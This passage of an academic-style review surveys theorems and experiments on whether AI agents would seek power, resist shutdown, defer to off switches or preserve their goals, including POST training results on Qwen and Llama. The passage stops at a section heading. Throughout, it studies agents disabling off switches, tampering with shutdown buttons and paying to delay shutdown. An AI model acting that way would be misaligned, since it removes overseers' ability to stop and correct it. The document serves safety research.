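Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals applies to permuted goals too. The most natural defence of the theorems is that an agent that wants to shut down is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many permuted goals that favour staying on. Thorstad replies with the example of a man who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbery at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that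 favour a crime, but it barely affects the chance that his upbringing would have made him a criminal. The same might be true of an AI that learns values imperfectly from imperfect data.

This objection would fail if training assigned utilities to outcomes nearly at random. Thorstad doesn't prove otherwise, and his reply relies on advanced systems being fairly good at learning values. But anyone who bases a forecast on a count of goals has to show that training is nearly random in this way, and the model contains no training process that could be used to show it.

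In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post presenting the original result, describing the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects to how the post portrays the role of reward in training, and considers the later work on retargetability more realistic. Even in that later work, Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that different rewards would give an advanced agent correspondingly different internal goals.

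Thorstad's second challenge, the Dreamland problem, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, called Dreamland, that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move between any two states, but it only does harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with four outcomes, replacing shutdown with 100 dream states gives a perfect maximizer a probability of 100/103, or about 97%, of choosing a dream state.

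A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but then developers could prevent power-seeking by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sensible agent would see all the dreams as much the same. If all 100 dreams share a single utility, the probability of choosing one falls back to 1/4. But this reply gives up the assumption that every state is equally eligible for every reward, and the original conclusion about shutdown relied on that assumption.

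The second reply is better and gives the defender a reasonable argument. People train AI agents to affect the world outside the computer, so the agents' goals will probably distinguish more finely between outcomes there than between dreams. That gives some reason to expect more goals to favour staying on. However, this argument depends on training and what people want from AI rather than on the number of states.

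Thorstad also questions whether an agent that keeps its options open would go on to take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but the theorems don't establish this. An agent that aims to save the whales or benefit humanity can also put itself in a better position to achieve its goals. This leaves a large gap between the theorems and catastrophic goal pursuit, which Thorstad distinguishes from mere usefulness.

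### Biases without a drive for power

A critic can also grant that goals are random and ask what follows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia is biased towards one of n options if the probability that she chooses it is above 1/n. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each, so any bias has to come from how probable the different desires are.

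Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The second confirms one of Bostrom's conjectures. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases only weakly support fears of catastrophe.

A short calculation illustrates the bias against chance. Suppose Sia can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and her utilities are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The coin toss's expected utility is the average of two utilities, so it is less likely than the utility of a single outcome to be very high or very low. The coin toss is the best option with probability 7/24, or about 29%, and A and B are each best with probability about 35%.

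The bias towards later choices explains why the probability of staying on is 3/4. A perfect maximizer favours staying on because it can then choose among three outcomes. If staying on led to only one outcome, the probability would be 1/2, and survival itself would give no advantage. In Dreamland, the bias reverses because the extra choices come from not staying on.

Gallow also argues that acquiring resources can have drawbacks. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the delivery. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be very small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires, which were supposed to be unknown. Having more options can itself be a drawback, because the agent has to spend effort considering them and other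 agents may resent its having them.

Gallow's conclusion does not rule out the danger. A slight bias could matter a great deal for a very capable agent, and Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that goals are drawn at random. If training favours goals that need many resources, AI agents might seek those resources even though agents with randomly chosen goals would not.

### Goals that fit the training record

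*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) replaces the set of all possible goals with a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's behaviour in the training situations is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

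Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. The rewards that its goal assigns to unfamiliar states didn't affect its behaviour in training, so permuting them produces another goal that fits the training record equally well, and the swapping argument applies again. If the agent can reach n states that it can revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals (3/4 when n = 3) lead it to avoid shutdown.

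Krakovna and Kramar list several more assumptions that the proof requires: the agent has learned a goal, training has in effect picked that goal at random from the compatible set, there are finitely many states and actions, the agent is patient, and no reward is negative.

The assumption about negative rewards has a large effect. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent can settle in any of three other states immediately, and all rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. Settling in a state yields its reward multiplied by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 10. The agent shuts down only if the reward for shutdown is more than ten times the best of the other three, which has a probability of 1 in 4,000.

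The conclusion reverses if the rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, as they might for an agent that has learned to dislike every step a task takes. The agent is still coherent, patient and optimal, but shutdown now brings one penalty and staying on brings an endless series of them. It therefore stays on only if one of the other penalties is less than a tenth of the penalty for shutdown, which has a probability of about 14%. The earlier model of Turner and colleagues avoids this problem because its agent receives the shutdown reward forever.

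Krakovna and Kramar answer the claim that good behaviour in training guarantees good behaviour afterwards. Many goals can fit the same training behaviour, and in CoinRun an agent learned the wrong one and pursued it competently. They do much less to answer Thorstad's point about permuted goals. Their theorem still gives equal weight to every way of rearranging the rewards for unfamiliar states, and their proof does not show that training works like this.

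CoinRun suggests otherwise, because the agent's goal in the new levels was simple and carried over from the old ones. A random draw over rewards for unfamiliar states would seldom have produced that goal. A neural network uses the same parameters in familiar and unfamiliar situations, so its preferences in the two are likely to be related. In terms of the four-outcome example, Krakovna and Kramar in effect set q to 0 in any new situation. But if an agent has learned to accept shutdown in many ordinary cases, q in a new case could be high or low, depending on exactly what the agent learned.

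Thorstad expects wrong goals of this kind to become rarer and milder as systems train on more varied data. He contrasts a simple game-playing agent, which learned to open chests with keys and then began collecting keys for their own sake, with a language model that can explain why this would be a mistake. The theorem requires a wholly unfamiliar situation, and broad training does make such situations less likely. But a system that can explain a mistake may still make it, and opportunities to gain great power over people may be among the situations that training covers least well.

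### Environments the proofs don't cover

The original theorems also idealize the environment by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant, although in most real tasks much is hidden. Turner and Tadepalli's central theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they see no way yet to apply it to partially observable processes with infinitely many states.

Even in small environments, the theorem requires exact symmetry. The options that require staying on must include a copy of the shutdown option that differs only in its state labels. Irregular randomness easily breaks this symmetry. Suppose that staying on always carries a 1% risk of an accident, a fifth outcome with its own random utility. Shutdown is then the only option that leads to one outcome for certain, so it has no exact copy and the proof fails. Yet a maximizer in the four-outcome example would still stay on with probability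 0.7475, compared with 0.75 without the accident risk.

Here the conclusion still holds, although the proof no longer applies. Turner and colleagues expect something similar in general, which seems likely for small irregularities. This is less clear for an agent that sees little of its environment, because the agent may not know which actions keep its options open.

### Tarsney's more general result

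Tarsney drops the earlier theorems' assumptions that the agent adds up rewards over time and that its environment has a particular structure. The agent can face any finite series of choices and chance events, and its utility function can rank the final outcomes in any way. Tarsney still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utility function is drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, and adds the assumption that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

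Tarsney defines an agent's power in a situation as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set surrounds the smaller one on all sides, the agent is practically certain to choose the first, because it can improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger set. Such an agent will also accept some disadvantage to gain the extra power, such as a small enough risk of an outcome it dislikes.

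Survival nearly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and if the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival leaves it at least as many options. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For these cases Tarsney considers, as in the earlier theorems, whether one set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of another. If it does, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, and strictly more likely if the copy lies wholly in the interior of that set.

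No measure of power can predict, for every pair of situations, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves this with two kinds of power, which an example with four outcomes illustrates. In the first situation, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

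An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, gets 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second, so it prefers the first, which protects it from the bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 and 1/2, so it prefers the second, which gives it a better chance of reaching its one good outcome. If the four utilities are independent and uniform, the two situations are equally attractive on average, and a random agent is equally likely to choose either. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about how the agents got their goals.

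The problem shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation can have higher expected utility than that, whatever the agent wants, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the model to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of controlling nearly everything. In a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent might want, the same theorems may be of very little use for predicting what AI systems will do.

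An agent may also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. If strong enough, this aversion defeats any claim that agents are certain to seek power. Tarsney suggests that weaker claims may survive, since someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. But developers can train for the aversion, and if they succeed for most agents, the two attitudes are no longer equally likely among the systems they have built.

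One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza, because any of them could get any combination by asking for it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. A forecast that AI agents will take power from people therefore needs premises about conflict as well as about the agents' goals, and Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would be a convergent goal.

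## Deference, self-modification and shutdown when the agent is less than ideal

The power-seeking theorems hold even when the agent is quite irrational. Other results depend more on the agent being ideal. Two of them seem reassuring. A robot that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off, and a perfectly rational agent is not harmed by being able to rewrite itself. A third is a warning that agents with complete preferences tend to interfere with their own shutdown buttons. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by deliberately making agents less ideal.

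### Deferring to a human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the off switch as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the human would gain or lose from a particular act. It moves first, and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If the robot is switched off, the payoff is 0.

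Suppose a robot can act at once or wait for a human to allow or stop the act, which is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who knows the act's value and never errs will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is better because the human's decision depends on the act's value. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth only 1.

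Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The robot should defer even to a human who is wrong 39% of the time.

This tolerance comes from the robot's own uncertainty, though. If the act is good with probability p, and p is above one half, acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (p − e). The robot therefore waits only if e, the human's error rate, is less than 1 − p, the probability that acting would be a mistake. When p is 0.9, the human must err less than 10% of the time, and when p is 0.99, less than 1%. In the limiting case, where the robot is certain what the human wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

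Their own model of human error is kinder to deference, because the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability of allowing an act worth U is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, the human gets an act worth 10 wrong 12% of the time and an act worth 1 wrong 45% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

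Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if something unrelated to the act's value, such as lightning, overruled it equally often. The first term offsets this loss when the robot is uncertain and the human responds to what is at stake. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool meets neither condition, because the task is clear and the toddler understands little about driving. The car therefore shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

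In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer. Beyond a certain point, however, the added uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of acts it has to choose among. They also point out that the robot in their game learns what the human wants only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

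### A robot that doubts the human's answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which deference is much more fragile. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she will approve 90% of the time and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average.

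Suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the robot mishears her or because she deceives herself about what she wants. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

so the robot books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. In the earlier example a robot with 90% confidence put up with errors of up to 10%. The limit is lower here because the stakes are lopsided: a mistaken refusal loses a booking worth 45 on average, while a correct refusal saves only 5.

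A free chance to listen before choosing would still never make this robot worse off by its own estimate. But if ε is 2%, it would listen and then book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem about the value of information covers only whether the robot should listen, and an off switch works only if the robot also obeys.

One could reply that a robot should ignore a person who is probably mistaken. Neth agrees that this can be rational, but observes that whether it is depends on the robot's initial beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game was attractive because developers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, but specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

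Higher stakes can make deference more or less robust, depending on whether the robot gives weight to the possible disaster. Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and would cause a disaster worth −500 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth 4.9, and waiting for the human's decision is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, where e is the human's error rate, so the robot waits for any human who errs less than about a third of the time. A robot that wrongly gave the disaster no weight would be certain that the act was good, and would not wait for a human with any error rate above zero. The off switch is therefore least reliable when the robot has overlooked the disaster that the human wants to prevent.

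Neth also questions two assumptions about how the robot reasons. The first is that it satisfies independence. An agent that violates independence by giving extra weight to the worst case will sometimes turn down free information because it might be misleading. The second is that the robot is certain it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Exact conditionalization takes an impractical amount of computation in general, and any machine can malfunction. If an agent gives even a small probability to updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it does best to refuse information. This proves only that such situations exist, and a robot might still defer nearly always. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals from people are too common to assume that failures will be rare.

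### When neither side sees everything

A robot can have reason to bypass a human who never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The code works either on version 1.0 of the operating system ("legacy" code) or on version 2.0 ("modern" code). Only the user knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table gives the value of running the code in each case.

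| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user can't tell which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so a user with that version refuses, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so a user with that version agrees. The average result over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this policy, the assistant ignores the off switch half the time even though its goals are identical to the user's.

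The user would have agreed to the plan in advance, so it isn't a betrayal. But it shows that an assistant won't necessarily defer to a rational human, even when they share the same goals. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, always asking would yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the reason to bypass the user would disappear.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, and that never deferring is optimal when the human's add nothing to the assistant's. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less, and so can giving the assistant less information. Letting the two exchange a limited message can also reduce deference, because it makes new joint plans possible, including some in which the assistant bypasses the switch. Better information never lowers their expected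 payoff, so a developer who watched only the payoff would miss the drop in deference. All these results assume that asking carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round and that the human is rational.

### The power to rewrite oneself

Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals is reassuring if those goals are good, because the agent should then keep them even when it can change its own code. Hibbard (2012) proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Ring and Orseau had argued that an agent whose utility is simply the reward it observes would tamper with its observations to maximize that reward. Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead, and showed that, under common assumptions, an agent able to modify its utility function will choose not to.

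Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion for agents that can change either their policy directly or the utility function behind it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, explain that this conclusion requires an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself, judges them by its present utility function, knows its environment perfectly and always takes the best available action.

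The condition about the present utility function matters most for a coffee-making robot that could rewrite itself to give an empty cup maximum utility. The robot refuses because it judges the rewrite by its present function, and after the rewrite it would stop making coffee. It would accept if it judged the future by whatever function it had at the time, since it would then count every empty cup as a success.

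Tětek and colleagues keep the conditions about foresight and present utility and relax the other two. They compare four kinds of agent, each with one small defect: it sometimes picks an act that isn't quite the best, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discounts the future at the wrong rate. For each, they work out the most future value the agent could lose after t steps of being free to modify itself.

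An agent can gain between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so the most it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). For the agent that chooses imperfectly, with errors of size at most ε, the worst loss is about

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

For the agent with a wrong utility function, it is about 2ε/(1 − γ), which doesn't depend on t. The table uses these formulas, and the matching one for wrong beliefs, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so the most an agent can expect is 10. The figures are accurate only up to a constant factor, and an error of 0.01 means something different for each defect, so the useful comparison is within each row.

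| Defect | Worst loss at step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice of acts | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 (everything) |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

For the agent with the wrong discount rate, too, the possible loss stays the same over time.

Discounting explains the first row. At step 1, losing everything from step 67 onwards counts for only 10 × 0.9^66, which is slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of that size could therefore accept a rewrite at step 1 that makes it useless from step 67 onwards. If it couldn't rewrite itself, it would reach step 67 with its judgement intact and lose at most about 0.01 there. The other agents always choose the act they judge best, so they never accept a rewrite that looks harmful to them, and their later selves keep acting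 on knowledge that is nearly right.

Making the agent more careful by reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 postpones the possible collapse by only 22 steps. Whether a nearly perfect agent resembles a perfect one depends on how long it runs. Over any fixed number of steps, the loss vanishes as ε shrinks to zero, which agrees with the theorem about perfect agents, but for any fixed ε above zero, the worst-case loss eventually becomes total.

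These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this way. Their calculation assumes that errors fall where they do the most damage, whereas ordinary errors might partly cancel out. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, that its utility doesn't depend on the change itself, and that nobody corrects it. The last assumption makes a large difference. If people restored the original design every 22 steps, the worst loss in this example would stay at about 0.1. This only works if the agent lets people correct it, so a developer can't rely on goal preservation as a substitute for an off switch.

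The most direct form of self-modification is changing one's own code, but Tětek and colleagues also count influencing the people in charge, exploiting one's own bugs and shaping the development of a later system. A trained system that cannot access its own parameters might still be able to do some of these things.

### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler doubt that even an ideal agent has to protect its goals. They distinguish choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing one's ends for good reasons, and hold that instrumental rationality covers only the first. On their view, an agent that abandons a goal is not instrumentally irrational at any moment, because it no longer has that goal and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has.

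Suppose a robot wants as much tea in the world as possible, and on Monday it can press a button that will make it want coffee instead from Tuesday onward. Making coffee would then get it what it wants, but it has to decide on Monday, while it still wants tea, and pressing the button will lead to less tea. Whatever makes the robot choose acts that produce tea will also make it leave the button alone.

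This reply seems right as a prediction of what an expected-utility maximizer will do, because such an agent evaluates each act by the utility function it has when it chooses. Southan, Ward and Semler address what rationality requires, and one can accept their view without expecting many agents to drop their goals. The bias Gallow found towards keeping one's desires is another reason not to expect this.

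The dispute does expose the assumption that an agent's goals extend past the moment they would be changed. The tea robot protects its goal because that goal covers how much tea there will be after Monday. A robot whose goal covered only Monday's tea would have no reason to prevent its goal from changing on Tuesday. Goal protection therefore requires goals that extend past the change as well as skill at finding means, and whether a trained system has such goals depends on what kind of goals training produces.

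### Why complete preferences make shutdown difficult

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The first, described earlier, covers agents that prefer one of the two resulting futures. Together, the theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when this requires giving up something they value.

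The first theorem doesn't assume completeness, but an agent with complete preferences can avoid its conclusion only by regarding staying on and being off as exactly equally good. Any small change in the value of either future makes one better than the other. If staying on is worth 10 and being off is worth 9.99, blocking the button is the better choice for an agent that loses nothing by doing so.

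Several designs try to maintain the equality artificially. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a varying correction to the agent's utility function so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as staying on. In the earlier button example, preventing a press lowered its probability from 0.5 to 0.1. If the correction is wrong by 0.1 in favour of staying on, the agent gains 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 by preventing the press. A modest loss of utility from tampering would outweigh that gain, so a small error is tolerable here. But if the utilities of the two futures differ by millions and the correction is wrong by 1%, the incentive is large again.

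Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. His dog prefers eating something disgusting on the pavement to leaving it there, but prefers dropping it once told to. A request to shut down can similarly change an AI agent's choice, either because the agent cares about respecting requests or because it treats the request as evidence.

For the second, suppose staying on is worth 10 and being off is worth 2, and a human's urgent request leads the agent to believe there is a 1% chance that staying on will cause a catastrophe worth −1,000. Staying on is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, which is less than 2, so the agent prefers to be off. The agent has complete preferences and, as Thornley assumes, doesn't care about tampering in itself.

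This is the mechanism of the off-switch game, and it has the same weaknesses. It fails if the agent doesn't regard the catastrophe as bad, or if the agent is so confident in its own judgement that it dismisses the request. An agent that cares about obeying requests avoids the second weakness. Thornley doubts that developers can easily train agents to be averse to tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad answers that this would take special training only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who told it to stop. Neither argument settles how trained agents behave, but together they imply that an advocate of the shutdown warning has to show that the agent will be badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned about it, even when people insist.

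### Dropping completeness on purpose

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes that developers remove the preference that causes the problem by training the agent to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down, and its length is the time until then. The agent would still prefer doing a job well to doing it badly in the same amount of time, but it would have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. As with the egg and the album, a small improvement to either would not create a preference. Such gaps in the agent's preferences needn't make it exploitable if it also follows the memory rule described earlier.

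Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality. Roughly, a neutral agent never gives up anything to make one trajectory length more likely and another less likely. Suppose early and late shutdown are equally likely, and the agent will score 10 if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late. It can give up 1 point, whenever shutdown comes, to make late shutdown 90% likely. Doing so would raise its expected score from 15 to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18, so a maximizer accepts. A neutral agent refuses, because its score would be 1 point lower at each length.

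*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train such agents. The agent does the same small task many times, choosing how long each run lasts, and its reward for a run shrinks each time it repeats a length. In a simplified version with two lengths, where one repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9, two perfect long runs earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while a perfect run of each length earns 2. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths and does best by choosing one at random. Training also divides the reward by the maximum available at the chosen length, so long runs have no advantage just because they offer more reward.

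Those first experiments used very simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extended them to neural networks that collect coins in small grid worlds, and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one grid world, the agent has two steps before shutdown and can press a button to gain a third. It can reach a coin worth 2 in the shorter time or a coin worth 4 in the longer time. An agent with ordinary training learns to favour one episode length. The ideal POST agent presses the button with probability one half, and always collects the most valuable coin it can reach in the time it has.

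On new grid worlds, two versions of the network agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 means choosing evenly between two lengths. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did, by 11% and 18%. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting their training worlds too closely, since ordinary agents did better in training but worse on new worlds.

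Researchers trained the language models on 2,048 written choices between better and worse trajectories of two lengths. They then tested the models on 500 new choices of this kind and 500 of a kind not used in training. In the second kind, a model could make it more likely that shutdown would come later by accepting a lower score for each trajectory length. As in the example with scores of 10 and 20, doing so always raised the expected score.

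| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts on which paying is the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training taught the models to choose lengths at random, and in the test this carried over to a behavior it had not taught directly. The probability of paying ended well below one half, so the training didn't just make the models more random. An earlier version of the experiment used a smaller Llama model, which was told explicitly that it could influence a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

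In the theory, a neutral agent never pays. A model that chose at random, with a 0.297 probability of paying on each of ten separate occasions, would pay at least once 97% of the time. A model that always took its most likely option would pay at a rate of 0.6% per occasion, which means it would pay at least once in ten occasions about 6% of the time. How close to neutral an agent needs to be therefore depends on how many chances it gets and how much damage one success could do.

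In further tests of what the models had learned, Qwen usually favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved the score for each length, was close to indifferent when it left the scores unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it lowered them. This is roughly the pattern the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. It may have learned a cruder rule, such as avoiding options that mention a change in shutdown times. Such a rule would still protect the off switch in similar situations, but the possibility makes it harder to attribute the success to POST.

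### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad argues that agents trained in this way perform worse than the published scores suggest. The usefulness measure in these experiments compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. In the grid world with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that picks lengths evenly collects 3 on average, while one that always delays shutdown collects 4, yet both count as perfectly useful. If the second coin were worth 100, the first agent would collect 51 on average and still get a perfect score.

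Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they will go to jail, they are better off not having paid their taxes. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly does its best for each length and ignores that it could bring about the longer one.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They keep it because an agent that maximized total coins would have to prefer longer trajectories, the preference they are trying to remove. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this in one of their next experiments. How much usefulness is lost will probably depend on the job. An agent that answers questions loses little by being unwilling to delay its own shutdown, while one that runs a long project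 may sometimes need to keep itself running.

Cullen and colleagues regard POST as a failsafe for agents that learn the wrong goals. It works only if developers can instil POST more reliably than good goals. Thornley thinks they can, because the length of a trajectory is easy to observe and the rule is simple. Nobody has compared how well POST and other safeguards carry over to unfamiliar situations. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that even a perfectly neutral agent might build other agents that resist shutdown, if that helped it at every trajectory length. The reply adds that such an agent wouldn't use extra resources to hide this in order to delay its own shutdown, which should make the attempt easier to notice. It also says that exact copies of the agent would be neutral.

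*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. It treats an instruction to shut down as part of each act that the robot and human communicate about, and lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown. One of its conditions is that preferences about the task and preferences about the shutdown instruction should be independent of each other. Non-Archimedean utilities drop the continuity axiom, so that one consideration can outrank another whatever the amounts involved. An agent built this way would deliberately violate two of the standard model's four axioms, completeness and continuity.

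### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result in 1956, the theory of the second best, that helps explain why small imperfections can matter so much. An ideal economy satisfies a list of conditions. They showed that if something prevents one condition from holding, it is in general no longer best to satisfy all the others. Correcting a second fault while the first remains can make matters worse.

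Suppose buyers will pay 10 − Q for each unit of a chemical when Q units are on sale, and each unit costs 2 to make. Competing firms will sell 8 units, while a monopolist will sell only 4 to raise the price. The total gain to buyers and sellers is 32 under competition and 24 under monopoly, so competition is better. Now suppose that each unit also causes pollution damage of 4 that nobody pays for. The net gain is then 0 under competition and 8 under monopoly. Breaking up the monopoly would bring the market closer to the textbook ideal but reduce the net gain from 8 to 0.

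The hotel robot is in a similar position. If it knows that its user's answers are misleading 2% of the time, it books without asking, but it would always ask if it wrongly believed that her answers were perfectly reliable. Correcting that belief makes it more rational and removes its deference. Neth considers building in the false belief, but thinks that an agent with such a poor understanding of people would do badly at many real tasks. Similarly, the ability to modify itself does no harm to an agent that chooses perfectly, but may make an agent that chooses almost perfectly less safe.

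None of this implies that nearly ideal agents usually behave very differently from ideal ones, and how different they appear can depend on what one measures. As the error rate in the hotel example rises from 0 to 1.2%, the expected value of asking falls smoothly from 40.5 to 40, a loss of just over 1%. At that point the robot switches from always asking to never asking. Judged only by the utility lost, the off-switch result would seem to hold almost exactly, even though the robot no longer lets anyone stop it.

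## When agreement among models counts as evidence

Turner and Tadepalli, Krakovna and Kramar, and Tarsney each changed the assumptions of the original power-seeking theorems, and all of them still found a tendency to stay on or keep options open. But every one of these models contains false assumptions, so their agreement may not be evidence about real AI systems. Philosophers of science call the search for results that hold across different models robustness analysis, and they have argued for decades about whether false models can support one another.

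### Independent lies

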